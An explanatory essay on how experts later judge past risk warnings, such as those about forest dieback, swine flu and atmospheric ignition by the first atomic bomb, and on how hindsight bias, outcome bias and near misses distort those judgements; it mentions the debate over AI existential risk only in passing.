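# How Past Risk Warnings Come to Be Judged Justified or Overblown, and Whether Those Judgements Can Be Forecast

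## What is being judged when experts look back on a warning

Scientists, engineers and officials regularly warn that some activity could cause serious harm, and years later other experts judge whether the warning was sound. They have done this for nuclear war, ozone loss, epidemics, food additives and many other dangers. The judgement is hardest when nothing visibly bad has happened, because the outcome looks the same whether the danger never existed, people prevented it, or they were lucky.

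In 1979 West German forest scientists began to warn that the country's forests would die within a few years unless industry, power stations and traffic cut the emissions that cause acid rain. The warning reached a wide public through *The Forest is Dying*, a 1981 series in Der Spiegel in which experts spoke of a time bomb. The federal government made power stations remove sulphur from their smoke, promoted catalytic converters and unleaded petrol, and spent 465 million Deutschmarks on some 850 research projects between 1982 and 1995. *Der Wald stirbt?!*, a history of the affair by von Detten, Metzger and Brüggemeier, notes that the forests plainly survived, but that this doesn't explain why. Cleaner air may have saved the trees, or their supposed illness may have been ordinary variation in how trees grow. Thirty years later there were still serious arguments for both explanations, and forest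 scientists still disagreed. The country may also have been lucky, if a run of better weather spared trees that pollution had weakened.

Choosing between these explanations requires estimating what would have happened without the clean-air measures, which nobody can observe. The botanist Otto Kandler pointed out in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* that sulphur dioxide in West Germany's industrial areas had already fallen drastically before the alarm of the early 1980s, while nitrogen dioxide and ozone in the forests hardly changed during that decade. These figures make it hard to give the new measures much credit for saving the trees. The argument is not conclusive, because power stations kept cutting sulphur after 1983, and acid that builds up in soil over decades need not follow yearly readings in the air. When prevention does work, it leaves little visible harm, so the danger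 looks smaller than it was (the preparedness paradox).

The same problem now affects the debate about artificial intelligence. Many researchers warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, while others think the fear is misplaced. The first group cites past dangers that people ignored or only just averted, and the second cites predicted disasters that never happened. *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (von Detten, 2010) describes how climate sceptics and climate campaigners likewise drew opposite lessons from the forest episode. People also bet on a prediction market about what experts in 2100 will think.

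### Terms

A warning is a public claim, made in advance, that some activity or condition could cause serious harm. The forest scientists made one in 1979. A verdict is a later judgement by experts that a past warning was justified, overblown or undecided, such as Kandler's conclusion that a decade of research had refuted the forest warning. Expert consensus is broad agreement among people with relevant knowledge, which surveys, published papers or assessment panels can reveal. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* gives the example of CFCs, industrial gases that scientists now broadly agree destroy stratospheric ozone.

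A false alarm is a warning of a danger that later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than claimed. Mazur cites the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, which research does not support. A missed warning is a sound warning that nobody acted on before the harm occurred. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes the case of lead in petrol. A counterfactual is what would have happened if something had been different. For example, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* reports that, according to modelling, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the March 2020 lockdown had begun a week earlier.

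Other writers use different definitions, which can change the verdict. In *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, a false alarm is any event that does not occur after a warning. A cyclone that veers away at the last hour would count, although the danger was real. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner use a narrower concept, the regulatory false positive. A case qualifies only if authorities took measures against an activity's suspected risk and later science supports, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent), the conclusion that the activity did not pose that risk. The supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism does not qualify because no regulator acted on it, though in ordinary speech it was a false alarm.

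Hansen and Tickner use the category "the jury is still out" for risks where the evidence remains uncertain or disputed. They put the long-term health effects of mobile phones there, reasoning that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof, because few warnings will be listed as false alarms if critics must first show safety with high confidence.

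### The parts of a warning

Someone who gives a warning usually makes claims about how the harm will come about, how likely it is, how large it will be, when it will arrive, and what people should do. Experts can check each claim separately, and they often find that some were right and others were wrong.

In the forest case, the mechanism is beyond dispute for heavy sulphur pollution but still open for the wider damage. Sulphur dioxide kills conifers. Kandler described dead trees along the ridge of the Ore Mountains, on the border between eastern Germany and the Czech Republic, and noted that conifers recovered around the Ruhr once the gas declined. But the warning also attributed thinning crowns across central Europe to accumulated stress from many pollutants. Kandler disputed this, citing a study of 7,016 survey sites in which damage correlated with the trees' age and elevation but not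 with air pollution. He also cited experiments in which living spruce branches enclosed for up to four years in either ordinary or purified air showed no difference in photosynthesis. Contrary to the theory, needle and leaf loss was lowest on acid soils. Von Detten and colleagues nevertheless list soil acidification among the hypotheses that nobody has refuted, after research into more than 100 proposed causes failed to produce a generally accepted explanation.

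The warnings about Germany's forests were wrong about the size and timing of the damage. Some scientists had predicted that the spruce and fir of the Black Forest would die off within ten years. In 1983 the German Board of Forest Economy expected that foresters would have to fell an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber the following year, about a fifth of the normal harvest. Annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 showed no such collapse, mortality did not rise, and forest inventories showed trees growing faster than before. A defender of the warnings can reply that they were conditional on emissions not being cut, and Germany did cut them. That reply has some force for the ten-year prediction, but much less for the claim that spruces and pines with symptoms would need felling within three years, because most of the remedies could not have taken effect by then.

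The recommended response has to be judged on separate grounds, because someone can think the forests were never dying and still approve of what the government did. The measures of the 1980s cut air pollution considerably, especially sulphur dioxide. Officials had drafted many of them in the 1970s, but economic interests had blocked them.

Probability is harder to check, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether an estimate was right. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, illustrate this with the fable's shepherd boy. Let *p* be the chance that a wolf is near, *C* the cost of calling out the villagers and *L* the loss if the wolf gets the sheep. Raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever *p* > *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith price an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, so the boy should raise the alarm at any probability above 10 per cent. He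 can therefore be right to raise every alarm even if as many as nine in ten are false.

American health officials faced a far larger version of the shepherd's choice in 1976, and declined to estimate *p*. A swine influenza virus had spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and killed one of them. More than a month later, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, there was no evidence for or against a coming pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disorder. The swine flu never reappeared. The incoming health secretary then commissioned a review from Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

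In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg complained that officials had treated several separate questions as one decision. A phrase like "strong possibility" did not separate the likelihood of a pandemic from its spread or its severity. An expert who expected a mild pandemic and another who thought a severe one remotely possible could both vote for immunisation without discovering that they disagreed. Officials also tied together two responses with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine soon, but mass vaccination could have waited for an agreed trigger such as a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted the advisers to say beforehand which evidence would change their plan and what they would do instead.

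Later judgements of the affair differ partly because they concern different parts of it. Hansen and Tickner class it as a regulatory false positive. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had publicly predicted a possible pandemic that February, defended his call for immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, arguing that it rested on the best science available in an unprecedented situation. The danger itself is also hard to estimate afterwards. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* includes a figure of 1.2 for the Fort Dix outbreak, meaning that each infected person passed the virus to 1.2 others on average. An outbreak can grow when this number is above 1. But recruits live at close quarters, and the number may have been lower outside the camp, so the estimate doesn't show whether the virus posed little threat to the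 country or died out by luck.

Experts can reach opposite verdicts on similar evidence because they judge different parts of a warning. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain in the United States as a real risk because a government research programme found damage in certain sensitive high-elevation forests, although most forests showed no known harm. Kandler acknowledged severe local damage in central Europe but called the forest warning refuted. Both verdicts can be correct, since Hansen and Tickner were addressing the claim that acid rain is harmless to forests, while Kandler was addressing the claim that it was killing them everywhere.

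### Who delivers the verdict

Scientific assessment panels pool measurements and published studies, and they mostly judge the hazard rather than the people who warned of it. Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies and academies, and turned to the journals only where neither existed. A panel's standard of proof affects what it can conclude. The International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before it classifies a substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and it had classified only one that way when Hansen and Tickner wrote.

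Some assessment bodies also owe their existence to a warning. ICP Forests, the European programme that monitors forest health, first met in Freiburg in 1985, at the height of the German alarm. Its anniversary report, *On the Pulse of European Forests*, describes the connection between air pollution and the damage of the 1980s as "largely debated", and gives climate change as a reason for renewed interest in monitoring. Such an organisation benefits if people keep worrying about forests, but it also has forty years of comparable measurements from many countries, which outsiders can request and check.

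Historians use archives, newspapers and parliamentary records, and they tend to ask how a society behaved. Von Detten and colleagues call the forest debate a success in handling uncertainty, pointing to cleaner air and better ecosystem research, without deciding whether the trees were dying. They also noticed participants recasting their own roles in a better light, claiming that they had known the truth all along or had argued as they did for strategic reasons. Von Detten doubts that anyone will ever reach a final judgement on the science. Mazur is more hopeful and holds that, given time, scientists do reach consensus on a wide range of alleged hazards. The two positions are compatible because the hazards differ. Researchers can still measure what CFCs do to ozone, but the forest verdict depends on what would have happened in the 1980s without clean-air laws, which nobody can test.

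People who took part in a decision know a lot about it, but they also have a stake in how it is judged. Many of the British policy-makers who handled BSE, or mad cow disease, before 1996 claimed to have been ultra-precautionary. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone examined the same decisions as outsiders in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* and found the claim unconvincing.

Official inquiries can draw on internal papers and question the people who made the decisions, but governments set their terms of reference. The BSE Inquiry had to judge whether the official response was adequate given what people knew at the time. It had no statutory power to make anyone attend, as Lord Donoughue told the UK Parliament (1998), though ministers expected officials to cooperate. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, set the terms of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which later found his own government's response "too little,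 too late". Governments rarely set up an inquiry when nothing has gone wrong, so inquiries produce many verdicts on missed warnings and botched responses but few on dangers that people prevented.

Surveys of specialists collect many separate opinions, and respondents can answer in private, which reduces the tendency to "group think" that Neustadt and Fineberg saw in expert panels. The result depends on whom the organisers count as a specialist, who replies, and how many parts of a warning a single question combines. A petition makes the last problem worse. In 1983, 132 leading German environmental and forest scientists signed an appeal for immediate cuts in air pollution to protect the forests. Some of them later stopped believing that pollution was the main cause of the damage, but most of those still supported the cuts as a precaution.

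## Coming true and having been reasonable

The German scientists who still supported the cuts after they stopped blaming pollution were judging the response separately from the danger. We can ask of any past warning whether the harm occurred, whether the warning was reasonable when made, and whether the response was worth its expected cost. The answers often differ. A man who moves his family uphill because he dreamed of a flood is right if the river rises the next day, but he had no good reason for his warning. An engineer who inspects a dam and correctly estimates a one in twenty chance of failure has given a reasonable warning, even though the dam will probably hold. The owners could still waste money by acting on that warning if the repairs cost more than the added safety is worth.

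A warning is reasonable if the evidence available when it was made supported it, whatever happens afterwards. If someone gave a harm a 10 per cent chance, the fact that it didn't happen doesn't by itself show they were wrong.

Judging the response means comparing its cost with the danger it removed. Roulston and Smith's shepherd boy could assume that the villagers would save the sheep. Most precautions only make a disaster less likely, so the rule has to count the reduction, Δ*p*, and not the whole probability. With *L* and *C* again standing for the loss and the cost, the response is worthwhile when

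Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a flood would do £10 billion of damage to a town, and a barrier would cost £300 million. An engineer estimates that the barrier would cut the chance of a flood during its lifetime from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. That reduction is worth 0.06 × £10 billion, or £600 million, so the town should build. A sceptic estimates that the barrier would cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That reduction is worth only £60 million, so the town should not build. If the barrier cuts the chance by the same proportion whatever the initial chance, the break-even point is an initial chance of 5 per cent. If the town builds and no flood comes, the money was still well spent, provided that the evidence favoured the engineer's estimate over the sceptic's. *C* has to include any harm the response does, such as the nerve disorder that followed the swine flu vaccinations, and people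 may go on disputing *C* and *L* long after they agree on the probability.

### How much one outcome can settle

Suppose nobody builds the barrier. The warner puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent, the sceptic puts it at 1 per cent, and no flood comes. We can compare their forecasts by the probability each person gave to the actual outcome, which statisticians call the likelihood. We can also use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better.

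| Outcome | Warner's likelihood | Sceptic's likelihood | Warner's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Flood | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.9801 |

Suppose the warner put the chance of a flood at 10 per cent, the sceptic put it at 1 per cent, and no flood came. The sceptic had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the warner 0.90, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a ratio of 1.1. An onlooker who had found the two equally credible should now give the sceptic's figure a 52 per cent chance of being the better one. If the flood had come, the evidence would have favoured the warner by 10 to 1, and the onlooker should have given the warner's figure a 91 per cent chance. The Brier scores are lopsided in the same way, with the sceptic's better by about 0.01 if there is no flood and worse by 0.17 if there is one.

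One quiet outcome is therefore weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Even if the warner's 10 per cent is exactly right, the sceptic will get the better score nine times out of ten. The warner does better only on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.090 against the sceptic's 0.098. Twenty-four independent quiet outcomes would favour the sceptic's estimate by nearly 10 to 1, and a single flood would then cancel that advantage.

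The same arithmetic applies to a real case, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven soon after launch in January 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reports that NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The 24 earlier shuttle flights, all safe, had favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1, whereas the loss favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was, may have raised the engineers' estimates. But the loss would have favoured even an estimate of 1 in 1,000 over the managers' figure by 100 to 1.

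When the feared event doesn't come, a judge has to look instead at the reasoning behind the warning.

### The fear of setting the air on fire

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the theory of an atomic bomb, which works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller asked whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more energy and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that they both thought further experiments would be necessary to rule the danger out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

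Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and said that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos. By Bethe's account, the question was settled well before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. The best-known written version of the argument, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, so it may differ somewhat from what the physicists had at the time of the test.

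A burning region of air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the region loses it. Hot nitrogen nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately overestimated the energy fusion would produce. They based the chance of fusion on the full geometrical size of the nuclei and assumed that each reaction released as much energy as was plausible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of only 1.6, but that was at more than 100 billion degrees.

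No bomb could heat the air to anything near that temperature. Bethe (1946) put the temperature around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, and even there the main nuclear reactions take millions of years. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but wanted a detailed new check before anyone tested an improved one.

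Some doubt remained. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by allowing a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had assumed. They called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. A calculation of this sort gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, then

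P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is seriously flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster would happen if the report were flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. A claim that something is impossible has the same weakness, since it only sets P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, to zero. Allowing for a flaw hardly changes a warning of 10 per cent, but it can account for most of the estimate when the calculated risk is tiny.

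Ord and colleagues say that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The doubt about ignition was mainly about the model. Weapons physicists did make a serious modelling error in 1954. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of two forms of lithium would not react. That error shows that the experts were fallible, but it is weak evidence against the argument that ignition would not happen. The bomb's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski and his co-authors assumed the worst about nitrogen and still found that the reaction would die out.

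### Compton's three in a million

The story that the physicists knowingly accepted a small chance of ending the world comes largely from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

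There are good reasons to distrust this. Many of Compton's supposed remarks to Buck repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, so it's unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the later calculations. Horgan also gives a different number, one in three million, which is a ninth as large. The 1946 argument compares rates of energy gain and loss, and doesn't produce a probability. To get a figure such as three in a million, someone would have had to add a judgement about how likely the argument was to be wrong.

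Bethe's statements became more confident over the years. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible", in reply to Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist who had revived the fear. In 1982 he said that he hadn't believed it from the first minute. New measurements justified some of the added confidence, but a recollection forty years later is poor evidence of how sure anyone was in 1942.

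The ignition warning did not come true and, on present knowledge, could not have. It was still reasonable, because Teller raised a specific mechanism, in a field he knew, when nobody had the measurements to rule it out. Doing the calculations to check it was also worth the effort, since they took a few physicists some weeks or months. Dudley's 1975 warning described the same harm but was much less reasonable, because by then he could have consulted thirty years of further work.

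### How low the bar should be

Price, a philosopher, was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that when wrongly dismissing a concern could lead to everyone's death, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

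He uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide, and suggests that the acceptable risk of a species-ending accident should be no higher. Compton's alleged limit of three in a million was thirty times as high. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

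An obvious objection is that this argument could be used to forbid almost anything, since an alarmist need only describe a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money with a fantastic promise or threat. Price accepts that the problem is real but says decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

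The expected-loss rule also requires a higher probability of disaster to justify a more burdensome response. In 1942 a very small probability was enough to justify some calculations, but halting the bomb project would have required a much larger one, because Oppenheimer and Compton feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Price's argument is therefore stronger as a case for investigating a danger than for stopping a technology, where delay may itself do great harm. The argument also depends on agreement about who the experts are. The physicists who raised the ignition fear were also the people best able to test it, whereas major figures disagree about AI, as Price acknowledges.

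### Whether a low-probability warning can ever be wrong

When a small chance of disaster is enough to justify a warning, a single outcome can't prove the warning wrong. If someone gave a 1 per cent chance of disaster and nothing happens, they can always answer that they had put the chance of that at 99 per cent.

Outcomes are better evidence about many warnings scored together than about a single one. If someone issues fifty independent warnings at 10 per cent each and none comes true, the warner was almost certainly exaggerating, because accurate probabilities would produce such a run only about half of 1 per cent of the time. With fifty warnings at 1 per cent, however, a clean run has a 60 per cent chance and is little evidence of exaggeration. It would take about 300 such warnings to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, and about a million if each risk were three in a million. Scoring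 warnings together can therefore show that someone habitually exaggerates moderate risks, but it can't test a claim about a very rare catastrophe. The cases also must not all depend on the same mistake, as annual probabilities of nuclear war may, and they must be chosen fairly, which is difficult for collections of past warnings.

Researchers can also check the claimed mechanism without waiting for the disaster. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the probability of fusion was smaller than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. For security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered, so they had little reason to favour a reassuring answer.

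After Dudley's letter, Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, went further. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a new calculation for a hypothetical 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the size of the largest bomb ever tested. It assumed that nitrogen fused up to five times as readily as its geometrical size would allow. The reactions in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy. For the oceans, the laboratory assumed more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and found that the reactions added 0.006 per cent. These results are far stronger evidence against the ignition warning than the world's survival of Trinity, which anyone who put the risk at three in a million would also have expected.

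A third way is to test predictions that should come true earlier if the warner's view is right. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought that an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium quite easily. Bethe told Horgan that they later found it very difficult. Deuterium fuses much more readily than nitrogen, so this setback for the planned hydrogen bomb was also good evidence that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air. Such a test helps decide between the warner and the sceptic only if they expected different results.

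None of these methods works equally well for every danger. Warnings that depend on human choices leave more room for honest disagreement afterwards, because a laboratory can measure how nitrogen nuclei behave but not what a head of government will do in a crisis.

### Credit, blame and luck

People who accept this arithmetic may still feel that a warner whose disaster arrived deserves more credit than an equally careful one whose disaster didn't. Philosophers treat this feeling as a case of moral luck, a subject that took its modern form in 1976 papers by Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), most people accept that we should judge others only for what depends on factors they control, yet they also judge by results. If two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and only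 one of them hits a child, most people put more blame on that driver, even though neither controlled whether a child was in the way. American law likewise generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for legislators, prescribes equal punishment for some attempted and completed crimes.

Adam Smith held that people deserve praise or blame only for their intentions. On that view, two officials who ignore equally sound warnings for the same reasons are equally at fault, even if disaster follows in only one case. But luck also affects people's intentions, through their character and the situations they face. Nagel thought that if we consistently refused to judge people for anything luck affects, there would be almost nothing left to judge. *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues instead that luck often does affect how much praise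 or blame someone deserves.

Michael Zimmerman's position lies between these and suits verdicts on warnings well. He distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. Only the driver who hits the child is responsible for a death, but both drivers may be equally blameworthy. Similarly, an official who ignored a sound warning and escaped disaster is not responsible for any deaths, but was just as careless as a colleague who ignored a similar warning and was less lucky.

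Outcomes can also bear on blame, apart from any moral luck, because they are evidence about what people did. Suppose a dam has a 1 per cent chance of failing after a careful inspection and a 2 per cent chance after a careless one. A failure doubles the odds that the inspector was careless, while the dam holding barely changes them. Investigators therefore have good reason to check the inspection records after a collapse, but they should decide how much to blame the inspector from what they find there, not from the collapse itself.

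## How knowing the outcome changes expert judgement

Investigators who read a dam's inspection records after a collapse know the outcome, which the inspector didn't. That knowledge can make the collapse look more predictable than it was. It can also make the inspector's decisions look worse, even to someone who knows exactly how likely a collapse was. If the dam had narrowly held, the same records might have looked reassuring. Psychologists have studied each of these effects, mostly with students and members of the public. Specialists judging their own field also have theories and reputations to protect.

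### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes how Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of obscure events and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One description covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of students read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended. Each of these four groups was given a different ending, so three of the endings were false.

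| Outcome | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported outcomes in all. Students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability in every case, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also differed in how relevant they judged the evidence to be. One piece of evidence was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

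Raising the probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare and may sensibly expect a similar war to go the same way. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who really didn't know. For one of the events, a case from psychotherapy, four groups were each told a different ending, and the probabilities they gave those endings added up to about 155 per cent. The total should have been close to 100, since all four groups were estimating what they would have thought without knowing the ending. A historian or an inquiry deciding what officials could have known has to judge how things looked to people who didn't know the outcome. Another set of students faced the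 same task when they guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

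Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure has a very similar title, and both studies looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent.

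Studies in the wider literature suggest that knowing the outcome has a modest effect on judgement. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that about 65 per cent of people who know an outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to roughly 0.35 standard deviations. It also found that the effect varied with people's familiarity with the task, so results from students may not apply to specialists.

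Even a modest bias can greatly change how people judge a warning about an unlikely danger. In Fischhoff's data, learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If the same doubling applied to a danger that really had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, people looking back would put that chance at about 18 per cent if the danger had occurred and only about 5 per cent if it hadn't. In the second case, someone who had warned of a 10 per cent chance would seem to have exaggerated the risk twofold.

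### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means that the result of a decision may affect how a judge rates it even when the judge knows the true odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by stating the odds in the question. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped work because of chest pains. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

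The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. Participants gave the physician's decision an average rating of 1.81 when the patient survived and 0.45 when the patient died. Only 44 participants said the outcome shouldn't count, and they showed the same bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Since nobody rated the decision without hearing a result, the experiment can't show whether survival raised the ratings or death lowered them.

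Most participants thought the outcome should count. A bad result can be evidence of carelessness, as with the dam inspector, but in these experiments the patient's death gave participants no reason to think worse of the physician. They had the same information as the physician, and Aiyer and colleagues made participants answer questions about the death rate before rating anything.

Knowing the outcome affects judgements of the response to a warning more than judgements of the danger. Critics could agree that a 10 per cent chance of a flood justified evacuating a town, and still rate the official who ordered the evacuation lower because the river stayed within its banks.

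### Near misses

People can find a near-disaster reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to evaluate a manager who had skipped some checks before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the same flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the unlucky one. In a separate task, people who learned that a Mars rover had survived earlier dust storms were more willing to drive it through another, although the stated risk of failure was the same.

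A smooth launch should lower an engineer's estimate of risk, and a near miss should raise it. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a flaw causes trouble on 40 per cent of launches or on 10 per cent, which puts the chance of trouble on the next launch at 25 per cent. A smooth launch is somewhat more probable if the true figure is 10 per cent, so it should lower the estimate to 22 per cent. Trouble is four times as probable if the true figure is 40 per cent, so it should raise the estimate to 34 per cent, even if the sun then saves the craft. A manager who counts both launches as successes lowers the estimate after the near miss, when it should rise. NASA had a similar record with the foam that broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank. The foam struck the shuttle on many flights without causing disaster, and in 2003 it fatally damaged Columbia.

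The direction of the effect depends on how people see the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became complacent after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, but more willing to protect themselves after those they saw as disasters that almost occurred. Two experts may therefore draw opposite lessons from the same close call.

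### What specialists do with close calls

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that an expert's theory is a good predictor of which lesson the expert will draw. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he studied how professional observers of world politics respond to close-call counterfactuals. These are claims that history nearly went another way, for example that a coup would have succeeded if its leaders had been more decisive. In the first study, experts tended to reject such claims when they conflicted with their preferred explanation of the past, which Tetlock called the "I was not almost wrong" defence. In the second, experts whose earlier forecasts had failed tended to accept close calls that made the failure look narrow, which he called the "I was almost right" defence. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who liked simple explanations and settled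 answers.

Some experts had wrongly predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would hold on to power. They could point to the coup of August 1991, when hardliners briefly detained Mikhail Gorbachev. Others had wrongly predicted that Quebec would leave Canada, and they could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

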